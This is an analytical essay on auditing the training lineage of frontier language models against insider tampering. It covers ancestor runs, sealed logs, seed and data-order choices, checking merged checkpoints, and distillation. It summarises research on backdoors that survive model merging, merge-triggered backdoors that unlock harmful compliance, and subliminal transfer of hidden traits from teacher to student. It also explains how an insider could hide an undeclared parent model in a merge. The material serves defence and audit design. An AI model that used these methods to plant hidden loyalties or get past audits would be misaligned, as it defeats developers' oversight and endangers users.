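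Checking for runs already listed also prevents endless loops. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so without that check the run would keep leading back to itself.

Selection among candidates and lessons from earlier runs need separate treatment. For selection, the developer records the candidates, their scores and who chose, but doesn't trace the rejected candidates. If somebody had tampered with the selected checkpoint, the list already includes it. Lessons that researchers carry from one run to the next also create no link, because their effects show up in a run already on the list.

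Including the larger teacher's history can increase the count. If that history also contained 56 runs, with none in common, the total would reach 111. If it included a still larger teacher, the list would grow further, so the rule needs explicit stopping points.

One disadvantage of the ancestor rule is that it depends on the developer's records of how runs are linked. If a link is missing, the audit misses that run and everything behind it. The rule also makes the developer reveal more of its training recipe than the weights rule does, including which teacher models contributed and which experiments were useful enough to keep.

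### Where to stop

The trail ends naturally at a run that started from random weights, but an auditor still needs to check that they were random. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could fake a transcript by claiming that a finished model's weights were its "random" starting point. They would therefore require the developer to calculate a seed from the dataset and generate the starting weights from it, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. If a run started from an existing model instead, the developer must either trace that model's history or give an accepted reason for stopping there.

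**Public resources.** Casper and colleagues exempt open resources partly on grounds of capability. That reason doesn't apply to tampering, because a publicly downloadable model may still contain a backdoor. Their six-month rule for a developer's own releases doesn't help much either, because a poisoned dataset is no safer after six months.

There is still a practical reason to stop at a public resource, since the developer often can't obtain its history and other people can examine the same file. The developer should record the exact version with a *fingerprint*, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. It should also record who chose the resource and whether anyone at the company helped make it, because an insider could publish poisoned data under another name and then download it.

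A closed commercial model that the developer queries over the internet doesn't qualify, since outsiders can't inspect its weights. The declaration should list it as an unresolved origin unless an auditor has already attested it.

**An ancestor may already be attested.** If an auditor has traced a teacher under the same rule, the next auditor can accept that result after checking that the fingerprints match. Auditing later releases then takes much less work, because most of their ancestors will already have passed. The earlier audit must have been at least as demanding as the new one. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so an AAL-2 result for a teacher can't support an AAL-3 conclusion about its student.

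An old attestation can also become weaker even if the weights haven't changed. Banerjee and Aarne expect researchers to keep finding new poisoning methods, so a model that passed last year's checks might fail this year's. The developer should keep the ancestor model's records so that an auditor can check it again.

**Models that predate record-keeping.** *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that methods based on training transcripts can't help with checkpoints released before anyone kept a transcript. For an old base model, the declaration can give a fingerprint and limit the attestation to what happened afterwards. This exception needs a fixed cut-off date, or a developer could present a new model as an old one whose records had been lost. Forethought gives a reason to set the date early. If research shows that defenders can succeed only when all training data is on record, companies may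 need to start building record-keeping systems well before the threat becomes serious.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar approach to files that arrive without adequate evidence. A gate allows, quarantines or blocks each model, dataset or software package before it enters a trusted environment. For example, a third-party checkpoint with no signature would stay in quarantine until someone supplied the missing evidence. Tan and colleagues present a design and a test plan but no results, and they accept that scanning a file cannot reveal a subtle backdoor. Even so, quarantining a file with no recorded history is a better default than assuming it is clean.

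### Graded duties

No single rule is enough, but the ancestor rule and whole-cluster logging make up for each other's weaknesses. The company would have to keep full records of ancestor runs. Every other run would need only an entry in a sealed automatic log. Nobody at the company could alter this log, and the auditor would open it only for a reason.

| | The 56 ancestors | The other 2,960 runs |
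|---|---|---|
| Who makes the record | Software, with the team adding explanations | Software alone |
| What it contains | Starting weights, data and the models that wrote it, code, settings, seeds, outputs, and the people able to change the run | Time, account, chips used, and fingerprints of the files read and written |
| Who reads it | The auditor, for every run | The auditor, when something needs explaining |

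Much of the full record follows Tan and colleagues, who propose that developers sign such details and bind them to the fingerprint of the file they describe. The record adds the names of people who can change the run, to help catch insiders. Auditors with $1 million could then spend nearly $18,000 on each of the 56 entries, instead of about $330.

A run can move from the lighter duty to the heavier one. Suppose a researcher abandons an experiment, and six months later a colleague finds that it generated some useful maths problems and adds them to a training set. The experiment then becomes an ancestor. The developer can use the log to establish which files it used, even though nobody had expected the run to matter.

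If the developer had wrongly left one ancestor run off the list, opening 60 of the 2,960 sealed log entries at random would find it only about 2 per cent of the time. Software can instead compare all the fingerprints and flag any file that an undeclared run wrote and a declared run later read.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published model for this division of duties. Scientists explore without recording anything. When they want an outside check, they post a "blueprint" giving the dataset, architecture, settings and procedure for one candidate run, then train under it while a second scientist trains a reference model. Nguyen and colleagues chose this arrangement because researchers rarely know the right procedure until they have tried several, so requiring them to fix it in advance leads to premature or vague commitments. This problem is also the strongest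 objection to pre-registering experiments at a frontier company.

SciCheck does not verify how the scientist arrived at the blueprint, so it would not trace an earlier experiment that produced part of the dataset. The sealed log is meant to cover that gap. SciCheck also requires too much compute for frontier models. Checking a run took between 1.5 and 2.3 times the compute of one retraining, mostly for the reference model, and the largest network tested had about 500,000 parameters. A developer could allow the same freedom to explore without adopting the reference run.

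Secrecy remains the developer's most serious concern, because full records of 56 ancestors would show how to make the model. Baker and colleagues suggest checking sensitive declarations on a cluster that both sides have secured, which would accept large amounts of information but release little more than a verdict. They say such clusters still need to be built. Until then, the developer could publicly declare the number of ancestors of each kind and every stopping condition used, and give the details only to the auditor.

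Some of this secrecy also protects the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies send details of their insider defences to regulators in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit those details. A complete lineage could also help such an employee by showing which small experiment feeds the next release and has the fewest people watching it. Few employees should therefore see the whole record, though the auditor must.

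## Ablations and discarded runs

Under the graded duties, 2,960 of the example developer's 3,000 experiments would get only an entry in a sealed log. Real developers spend most of their research computing outside the final training runs, so they need a good reason to leave that work out of the full record.

### How much work lies outside the final runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares three companies. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, compared with 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. They were a minority of spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve months.

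The Chinese companies' spending totals come from their stock-market filings, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the models that each company released about a quarter after the spending period and converted their training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The example model's pretraining could cost from about $220 million to $1 billion, assuming that chips reached 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent.

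These figures also measure spending rather than computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The OpenAI figure is also old. Epoch AI puts the company's compute commitment for 2026, for all purposes, at about $50 billion. R&D took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic has also started to publish data on how it allocates compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

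*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 82.2 per cent went to development. Development's share was 68.5 per cent in pretraining, 97.5 per cent in mid-training and 97.1 per cent in preference tuning, where the team used more than 30 GPU-hours on trials for every GPU-hour of final training. An earlier paper on the same laboratory's models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), found that development had about half the impact of training, or a third of the combined total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase in development's share to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

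Moshi, the French speech model, is an even more extreme case. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that its final runs used less than 4 per cent of the compute. A few large trials accounted for much of the rest. Just 19 of the 3,534 logged runs used 30 per cent of the logged compute. The hypothetical developer would need some large trials too. At the typical size assumed earlier, its 3,000 experiments add up to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 per cent of its pretraining compute.

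Some work outside the final runs can shape the released model, so it should not all be treated as discarded. Denain and Wu's remainder includes two such kinds of work: generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Olmo 3's developers used another 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate and filter post-training data on a separate supercomputer with different chips, so a log of their main training cluster would not have included this work.

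*It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes a project in which most of the computing went into writing the training data. The team built a set of small language models on SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion machine-written tokens. Including development, the work took 16,044 GPU-hours:

| Work | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 10,804 | 67% |
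| Training | 4,936 | 31% |
| Fine-tuning | 195 | 1.2% |
| Evaluation | 71 | 0.4% |
| Embeddings (numerical codes used to find related passages) | 39 | 0.2% |

Helper models fine-tuned on 133 million tokens from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the corpus, which contains about 600 tokens for each one Gemini supplied. All fine-tuning took 195 hours in total, but an insider who tampered with the helpers at that stage could have influenced almost all the data the final models were trained on.

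### What survives an experiment

Some experiments contribute only a lesson to later training. The SYNTH team retrained its 600-million-parameter model without the worked reasoning in the corpus, keeping the seed and the number of tokens the same. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3 to 22.0 per cent, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. A developer who learns from such an ablation to keep reasoning text carries over no weights or data, so a log entry is enough. The European Commission likewise excludes lessons learnt by humans from its compute count.

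Developers use other experiments to choose a setting or the checkpoint that goes forward, as the Olmo 3 team did when it compared learning rates in fine-tuning. The rejected runs are not ancestors, but the developer should record the choice with the run it affected.

An experiment becomes an ancestor when someone reuses its weights or data. Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3.1 by continuing their best reinforcement learning run. Moshi's developers trained a variant of the main model to turn written scripts into spoken conversations, then fine-tuned Moshi on the recordings. That variant needs a full record even though it was only used to make data. An experiment that both settles a question and supplies data also needs a full record.

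### How much a choice can convey

If every candidate is clean and an insider can only pick one, the choice can convey at most log₂ *N* bits, because *N* candidates allow at most *N* different outcomes. For 3,000 runs, the limit is about 11.6 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey 16.6 bits, so an insider can convey less information by picking a run than by writing a single token of training text.

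The limit can also be put as a probability. If a fraction *p* of clean runs would acquire some trait by chance, then

chance that the chosen run has the trait ≤ *N* × *p*

If an insider could choose the release from 3,000 independent clean runs, a trait that arises in one clean run in a billion would have at most a three in a million chance of reaching it. A detailed loyalty to a named person, with rules about when to hide it, is presumably at least that rare, but a vague leaning may be more common. If one run in a thousand produces a model that slightly favours a certain company's products, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 3,000 will. The insider would have to test the candidates to find it, and the sealed log would record any tests run on the developer's cluster.

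This bound applies to a single choice, but developers make many. Picking one of eight candidates 20 times in a row conveys up to 60 bits, and the multiplier on *p* grows from 8 to about 10¹⁸. If each round starts from the previous winner, the insider can build up a trait over successive rounds, as in selective breeding.

Data filtering can involve far more choices. Someone who freely decides whether to keep each of a million samples can convey up to a million bits, which is closer to writing the dataset than to picking from a list. A fixed rule removes most of that freedom. The Olmo 3 team set a success rate above which it would drop a problem, and the test results then determined which problems stayed. An auditor can apply the same rule to the same results and compare the resulting list of problems with the team's.

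The bound also doesn't account for what the candidates contain. An insider who has tampered with one of four checkpoints could lead an honest colleague to pick it by weakening the other three or by training the tampered one on the test questions. The auditor would examine the chosen checkpoint's history because that checkpoint is an ancestor of the final model, but might need the rejected checkpoints to discover that the comparison was unfair. Four checkpoints of the example model take up eight terabytes, so the developer could reasonably keep them until the audit ends.

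A training run that nobody has tampered with can still acquire an unwanted disposition by accident. If somebody notices the disposition and picks the run because of it, none of the training records will show anything wrong. The only evidence may be in the record of the choice, such as an unexplained decision to pass over a candidate with better scores.

### Seeds, data order and starting weights

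Training software sets the starting weights and shuffles the data using random-looking numbers generated from a single number, the *random seed*. A different seed gives a slightly different result, as it did in Olmo 3's two mid-training runs. An insider who trains with several seeds and keeps a favourite is still choosing among finished candidates, so the log₂ *N* limit applies.

An insider who can predict what a particular order of data will do can choose an order without training a model for each possibility. The concern goes back at least to 2021, when Shumailov and colleagues published *Manipulating SGD with data ordering attacks*, which covers interfering with training through the order of the examples. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of adjusting weights batch by batch.) *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) cites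 that work and looks for backdoors by repeating training. If the auditor repeated the training with the same malicious order, the repeat would not expose it, because an honest rerun would produce the same model.

Checking the finished weights may not help either. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in a large class of networks, a trainer can plant backdoors that are statistically undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. These backdoors let the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, which is very different from a secret loyalty. It remains an open question whether anyone could give a large language model a loyalty through seeds or data order alone.

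The theoretical limits at least show which freedoms deserve attention:

| What an insider chooses freely | Most that the choice could convey |
|---|---|
| One of 3,000 finished runs | 11.6 bits |
| One of eight candidates, 20 times | 60 bits |
| A 64-bit seed | 64 bits |
| Which of a million samples to keep | 1 million bits |
| The order of 690,000 training batches, as many as in Olmo 3's pretraining | About 12.4 million bits |

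Most orders probably lead to much the same model, so the last figure greatly overstates what an insider could do. Still, there is no need to let anyone choose the order. If the software shuffles the data from a 64-bit seed, the order can convey no more than 64 bits. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's rule for starting weights, which calculates the seed from the dataset, would also work for the order. An insider could make trivial edits to the data until a convenient seed came up, but a billion attempts would convey only about 30 bits. The developer should therefore record the seed, the rule that produced it and the shuffling code.

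### Recording a choice

For each choice that affects an ancestor, the developer should record the candidates, the criterion and who chose. An invented entry might look like this:

```
decision     which fine-tuned checkpoint goes to preference tuning
candidates   4 checkpoints, each with its fingerprint
withdrawn    1 run, which crashed at step 3,100
criterion    highest average on 12 named tests
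scores       71.2   73.9   73.6   70.8
chosen       the second
exceptions   none
chosen by    two named people, neither with access to the weights
```

The list of candidates has to include runs that crashed or that someone withdrew, or an insider could remove a strong rival before the comparison. The team should write down the selection criterion before it looks at the scores. With 20 tests, there are more than a million ways to choose which to average, so someone who sets the criterion after seeing the scores can justify many different choices. The team doesn't have to register experiments in advance, because it can set the criterion once the runs have finished.

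The tests also change during development. Ettinger and colleagues grouped their benchmarks using 23,000 scores from 70 outside models, then moved a few benchmarks between groups by hand and removed some that were too noisy. They had sound reasons, but changes like these affect every later comparison, so the developer should record who made them. Informal questioning is harder to document, but two people could do it separately and write down their preferences before discussing them.

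The answer to "who chose" may increasingly be an AI system. Morrison and colleagues already discuss research frameworks in which language models revise training recipes, and Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI. If an AI agent picks a checkpoint, the entry should identify the agent's exact version, its instructions and the person who approved the result. If the agent also writes training data, it is an ancestor and needs a full record.

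## Merged checkpoints

A developer with several good checkpoints can *merge* them by combining their weights arithmetically into one model. Merging involves no training and very little computation, so somebody could add an extra model to the merge without starting a training run that an auditor would notice.

### Two formulas

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ₁ to θₙ are the checkpoints, each a list of all the weights in a model, then

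θ_merged = *c*₁θ₁ + *c*₂θ₂ + … + *c*ₙθₙ, where *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ = 1

The coefficients *c* set each checkpoint's share. Olmo 3's mid-training merge, for example, gave each of its two runs a half.

The other common formula starts from a base model that all the parents descend from, and adds part of what each parent has learned since:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + … + λₙ(θₙ − θ_base)

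Here the coefficients λ don't have to add up to 1. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular method called task arithmetic, which sets every λ to 0.3 however many models there are. With six models the λs add up to 1.8, so the base has a coefficient of −0.8. If the λs add up to 1, the base cancels out and the formula becomes a weighted average.

Some methods adjust the differences before adding them. TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts where the parents changed a weight in opposite directions, and DARE drops changes at random. AdaMerging gives every layer its own coefficients and fits them using unlabelled data.

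Averaging checkpoints from one run smooths out random noise in training, while combining separately trained models tries to give one model the skills of several (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *WSM*). Checkpoints from one run share a training history, so the declaration only has to add which ones the developer used. Separately trained parent models each have their own data, teachers and people with access. The example model's two mid-training branches are separate runs, although they share the same pretraining.

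### Averaging as a routine part of training

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining so that the weights settle. The WSM (warmup-stable and merge) schedule keeps the rate constant and averages recent checkpoints instead.

Suppose a developer averages four consecutive checkpoints equally. All four contain the training before the first checkpoint, so it counts in full. Three contain the training between the first and second checkpoints, two contain the next stretch, and one contains the last. The average therefore gives these three stretches weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, much as if the learning rate had fallen in steps. Tian and colleagues show that a developer can imitate other decay curves by weighting the checkpoints differently.

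The test of the schedule started from a model with 16.3 billion parameters that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. Training continued for another 400 billion tokens, once with a falling learning rate and once with a constant rate and checkpoint merging. The merged model averaged 63.95 across the benchmarks, against 62.67 for the other. It still led after supervised fine-tuning, 64.07 to 62.90.

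NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger case, a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and tried averaging those from the last 125, 250 or 500 billion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best of the three averages beat the latest trained checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks. This advantage mostly disappeared once the team lowered the learning rate for the last 5 trillion tokens.

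Developers used most of these averages only to measure progress, including the one from Olmo 3's pretraining, but the base checkpoint NVIDIA chose for post-training was a merge of about 20 checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens. A declaration that listed only the last pretraining checkpoint would identify the wrong file.

In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the direction in which successive checkpoint averages are moving, then take further steps in that direction for as long as the model's prediction error on held-out text stays below that of the average. The result is still a weighted sum of checkpoints, but some of the coefficients are negative, so an auditor can't assume that every coefficient lies between 0 and 1.

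### Whether a hidden behaviour survives

Merging doesn't dilute tampering that all the parents share. If somebody altered the example model's pretraining run, both branches inherited the alteration, and averaging them passes it on in full.

Researchers have mostly studied what happens when only one parent is compromised. They plant a backdoor in that parent, merge it with clean models and count how often the trigger still produces the attacker's chosen response. Merging often weakens ordinary backdoors. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) merged backdoored versions of BERT, a small language model, with a clean one in equal parts. On a sentiment-classification task, the backdoors' success rates fell from 82–100 per cent to 35–66 per cent. When they merged five models with different backdoors and one clean model, the rates fell to 4–48 per cent. Some of the remaining successes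 were ordinary errors, since a clean model gave the attacker's answer to 4–41 per cent of the same inputs. Across their experiments, merging reduced attack success by about 75 per cent on average. *BadJudge* (2025) uses merging to defend language models that grade other models' answers.

Backdoors designed to survive merging are much harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues showed this for image classifiers, and Yuan, Xu and colleagues showed it for language models (*Merge Hijacking*, 2025). Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues tested one tampered model among ten (*Backdoor Vectors*, 2025). Chen, Chen and colleagues made a backdoor that activates only after the merge (*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, 2026).

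| Study | Models | Merge | Ordinary backdoor, after merging | Merge-specific backdoor, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP image classifiers | 1 tampered model of 6, five methods | 0–28% | 97–100% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 of 3, four methods | 0% | 92–100% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | CLIP image classifiers | 1 of 10, each with λ = 0.1 | Under 1% | 12–100% |
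| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-3.5-9B | 1 of 2 or 3, three methods | Not tested | 86–96% |

A small share can be enough, as the tests with λ = 0.1 show. Yuan and colleagues found that their backdoor was weak at the lowest shares but highly effective by 0.2. It also survived when they fine-tuned the merged model on 300 clean examples.

Chen and colleagues' result is the most awkward for an auditor. On its own, the tampered parent refused every harmful request in their tests, with or without the trigger. After they merged it with clean models, the trigger made the merged model comply with most harmful requests. A detector they tried scored 50 to 57 on the tampered parents and 94 to 100 on the merged models, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. Auditors should therefore test the merged model even if every parent has passed. *When Safe Models Merge into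 Danger* (2026) also deals with parents that seem safe separately, and points out that the triggers in earlier attacks gave defenders something to look for.

These experiments may understate what an insider could do. In most of them, the attacker is an outsider who uploads one model without knowing what it will be merged with, whereas an insider may know every parent and coefficient in advance. On the other hand, the behaviours tested were fixed responses to a trigger in models far below frontier size, and none was a secret loyalty.

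*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples also misbehaves on unrelated questions. The merge methods designed to reduce interference between parents weakened both the trained behaviour and the broader misalignment the most, and their effect on the misalignment was somewhat larger. A loyalty might be similarly fragile, but someone who wanted it to survive merging could test for that before the release.

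### Recomputing the merge

An auditor can check which models went into a merge without knowing whether a hidden behaviour would survive it. The auditor repeats the sum using the declared parents and coefficients, then subtracts the result from the developer's merged file. If the declaration is accurate, the difference should be zero. None of these studies tests this method, but it follows directly from the formulas.

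Suppose the example developer declares that it averaged its two mid-training branches, *A* and *B*, with a coefficient of 0.5 each. In fact, an insider used 0.45 of each branch and 0.1 of an undeclared model, *C*. Then

remainder = (0.45*A* + 0.45*B* + 0.1*C*) − (0.5*A* + 0.5*B*)

= 0.1 × (*C* − the average of *A* and *B*)

For three of the trillion weights, the figures might be:

| | *A* | *B* | *C* (undeclared) | Declared sum | Merged file | Remainder |
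|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.010 |
| Second weight | −0.500 | −0.480 | −0.490 | −0.490 | −0.490 | 0 |
| Third weight | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.066 | −0.004 |

The second weight shows no trace of *C* because *C* happens to equal the average there. The whole remainder would be zero only if *C* equaled the average at every weight, and then adding *C* would have changed nothing.

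The remainder also helps to identify the extra parent, because it is one tenth of *C*'s difference from the declared average. If the auditor finds a suspicious file on the cluster, it can subtract the declared average from that file and check whether the result is proportional to the remainder.

The same arithmetic can distinguish tampering from a clerical error. If the team had actually used 0.6 of *A* and 0.4 of *B*, the declared sum would also be wrong, but the auditor could eliminate the remainder by solving for the best-fitting coefficients. With *C* in the mixture, no coefficients for *A* and *B* alone would eliminate the remainder, unless *C* were a blend of the two.

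The check takes only about four operations per weight, or 4 × 10¹² in total, compared with 1.8 × 10²⁶ for the example model's pretraining. The main burden is storage, since the developer has to keep every parent until the audit. At two bytes per weight, 20 checkpoints of a model the size of Nemotron 3 Super would fill about 4.8 terabytes.

### Where the check falls short

Rounding can hide a small remainder. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. This rounding can move a weight of 0.21 by up to about 0.0005, so the remainder of 0.010 in the first row would still stand out, but a lightly fine-tuned *C* might differ from its relatives by much less. If the auditor can run the developer's own merging code at the same precision, the output should match the developer's file exactly, and even a tiny difference needs explaining. Otherwise,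 the auditor can look for a pattern across many weights, because fine-tuning tends to change weights along relatively few directions, while rounding errors are scattered.

Training after the merge is a bigger obstacle, because after even one further step the weights no longer equal the sum. Both Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super had more training after their merges. The developer has to save the merged file before training resumes, so that the auditor can recompute the merge to check that file and check the next run separately, for instance by replaying segments of it.

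The check also cannot detect tampering inside a declared parent. If an insider poisoned *A* during mid-training, the remainder will still be zero. The insider could also hide *C* by mixing it into *A* before the merge. Replacing *A* with 0.8*A* + 0.2*C* and averaging the result with *B* still gives *C* a coefficient of 0.1, but now the declared sum matches the merged file. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the parent file with the fingerprint that the training software recorded when the run ended.

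### What to record

A compute total such as the European Commission's doesn't identify the parents, so for each merge that leads to the release, the developer should record:

- the fingerprints of every parent, any base model and the merged file, and the run that produced each parent
- the exact coefficients, including separate ones for each layer if the method uses them
- the merging code, its settings, the number format and the random seed, if the method drops changes at random
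- every combination the team tried, recorded like any other choice among candidates.

Teams can easily overlook the last item because trying another combination takes so little effort. Choosing among three fixed windows, as NVIDIA did, conveys at most 1.6 bits. A free search over merges of 20 checkpoints can convey up to 36 bits, because there are about 69 billion ways to divide a merge among them in steps of 0.05. An insider who had tampered with one parent could also try different mixtures until one kept the hidden behaviour and still passed the company's tests.

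If a method such as AdaMerging sets the coefficients automatically, the record should include the data used to fit them, since anyone who can alter that data can change how much each parent contributes.

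## Distillation from internal models that are never released

An auditor can check a merged model by recomputing the sum of its source models' weights. Distillation has no equivalent check, because teachers influence the student only through their outputs, often over billions of tokens. Several developers now combine specialist models by distillation instead of merging.

### Fixed answers and the student's own answers

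In the older form of distillation, the teacher generates a set of answers and the student trains to reproduce them token by token. The student trains only on continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

*On-policy distillation* avoids the mismatch by training the student on its own answers. At each position in the student's answer to a prompt, the teacher calculates the probability of every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all report using some version of it.

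The usual measure of the gap between the two models is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(student ‖ teacher) = Σ *p*_S(*v*) × ln[*p*_S(*v*) ÷ *p*_T(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. *p*_S(*v*) is the student's probability that *v* comes next, given the text so far, and *p*_T(*v*) is the teacher's. The logarithm is positive where the student gives a token more probability than the teacher does, and negative where it gives less. The factor in front weights each token by how often the student would write it. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

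| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "no" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.330 |
| "perhaps" | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.220 |

The total is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Training averages it over all positions in the student's answers and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The forward KL divergence uses the teacher's probabilities for the weighting instead. Zhang calls the reverse form a principled default for on-policy training, because answers sampled from the student already supply the formula's weighting.

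Developers can compute the whole sum, only the terms for the teacher's most likely tokens, or an estimate based on the single token that the student generated. This choice matters to an auditor because it determines how much information is transferred from the teacher at each position.

### Teachers behind current models

DeepSeek (2026) used more than ten teachers to make DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. The company trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as maths, coding or instruction following, by fine-tuning the base model and then applying reinforcement learning. The final model then learned from all of them by minimising

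*w*₁*D*(student ‖ teacher₁) + *w*₂*D*(student ‖ teacher₂) + … + *w*ₙ*D*(student ‖ teacherₙ)

where each *w* reflects the importance of that teacher. DeepSeek computed the divergence over the full vocabulary because estimates from single tokens often made training unstable. Its software can handle an effectively unlimited number of teachers, each with trillions of parameters.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, distilled from twelve specialist teachers. Upstage sent each prompt to exactly one teacher and used full-vocabulary reverse KL as the only training objective during distillation. The specialists covered reasoning, several kinds of agent work, and preference and alignment, including separate teachers for safety and for knowing when not to answer. Upstage calls such a specialist "neither balanced nor deployable alone",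 which is a practical reason not to release it.

Each Solar teacher sends 4,096 numbers per position instead of 196,608 probabilities, which the student's software can rebuild from those numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, that is up to 65,536 bits per position, compared with about 17.6 bits for one written token. Much of that capacity is probably redundant, but it leaves far more room for a hidden signal than text does.

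Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes merging experts through on-policy distillation, for a 501-billion-parameter model. A teacher can be larger than any model its developer has released. Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, from Llama 4 Behemoth, which was unreleased and still in training when Maverick came out. When a teacher is still in training, the declaration has to identify which of its checkpoints supplied the signal, because the teacher's name could refer to many sets of weights.

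### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design that most later work has followed:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to favour something, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
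4. A student trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when they trained a Qwen student on numbers from GPT-4.1.

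They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and that the teacher has since moved by a small amount δ. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights at θ₀ into a change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately *J*δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, then

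step = η*J*ᵀ*J*δ

step · δ = η|*J*δ|² ≥ 0

where η is the learning rate. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the outputs used for training don't reflect the teacher's change at all. Nothing in the argument requires the training inputs to have any connection with the trait. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different *J*, and the argument would fail.

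Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a toy network that classifies handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the network has extra outputs that play no part in the classification. The student trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on inputs such as random noise, without any digit images or labels, yet it gains some of the teacher's ability to classify digits.

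*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) both point out that the theorem covers only a single step near the shared starting point. Real distillation takes many steps, and long reinforcement learning may have moved the teacher far from that point. The theorem shows why transfer can happen, but researchers have to measure how much transfer occurs.

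### How reliably traits transfer

Nief and colleagues doubted that the effect was robust. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* sets how many directions it can change the model in. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when it had none.

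In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found instead that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. On 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. More distinct examples made transfer stronger, and full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than low-rank training did. A frontier distillation run has far more data than these experiments, so the 3 per cent figure is little reassurance.

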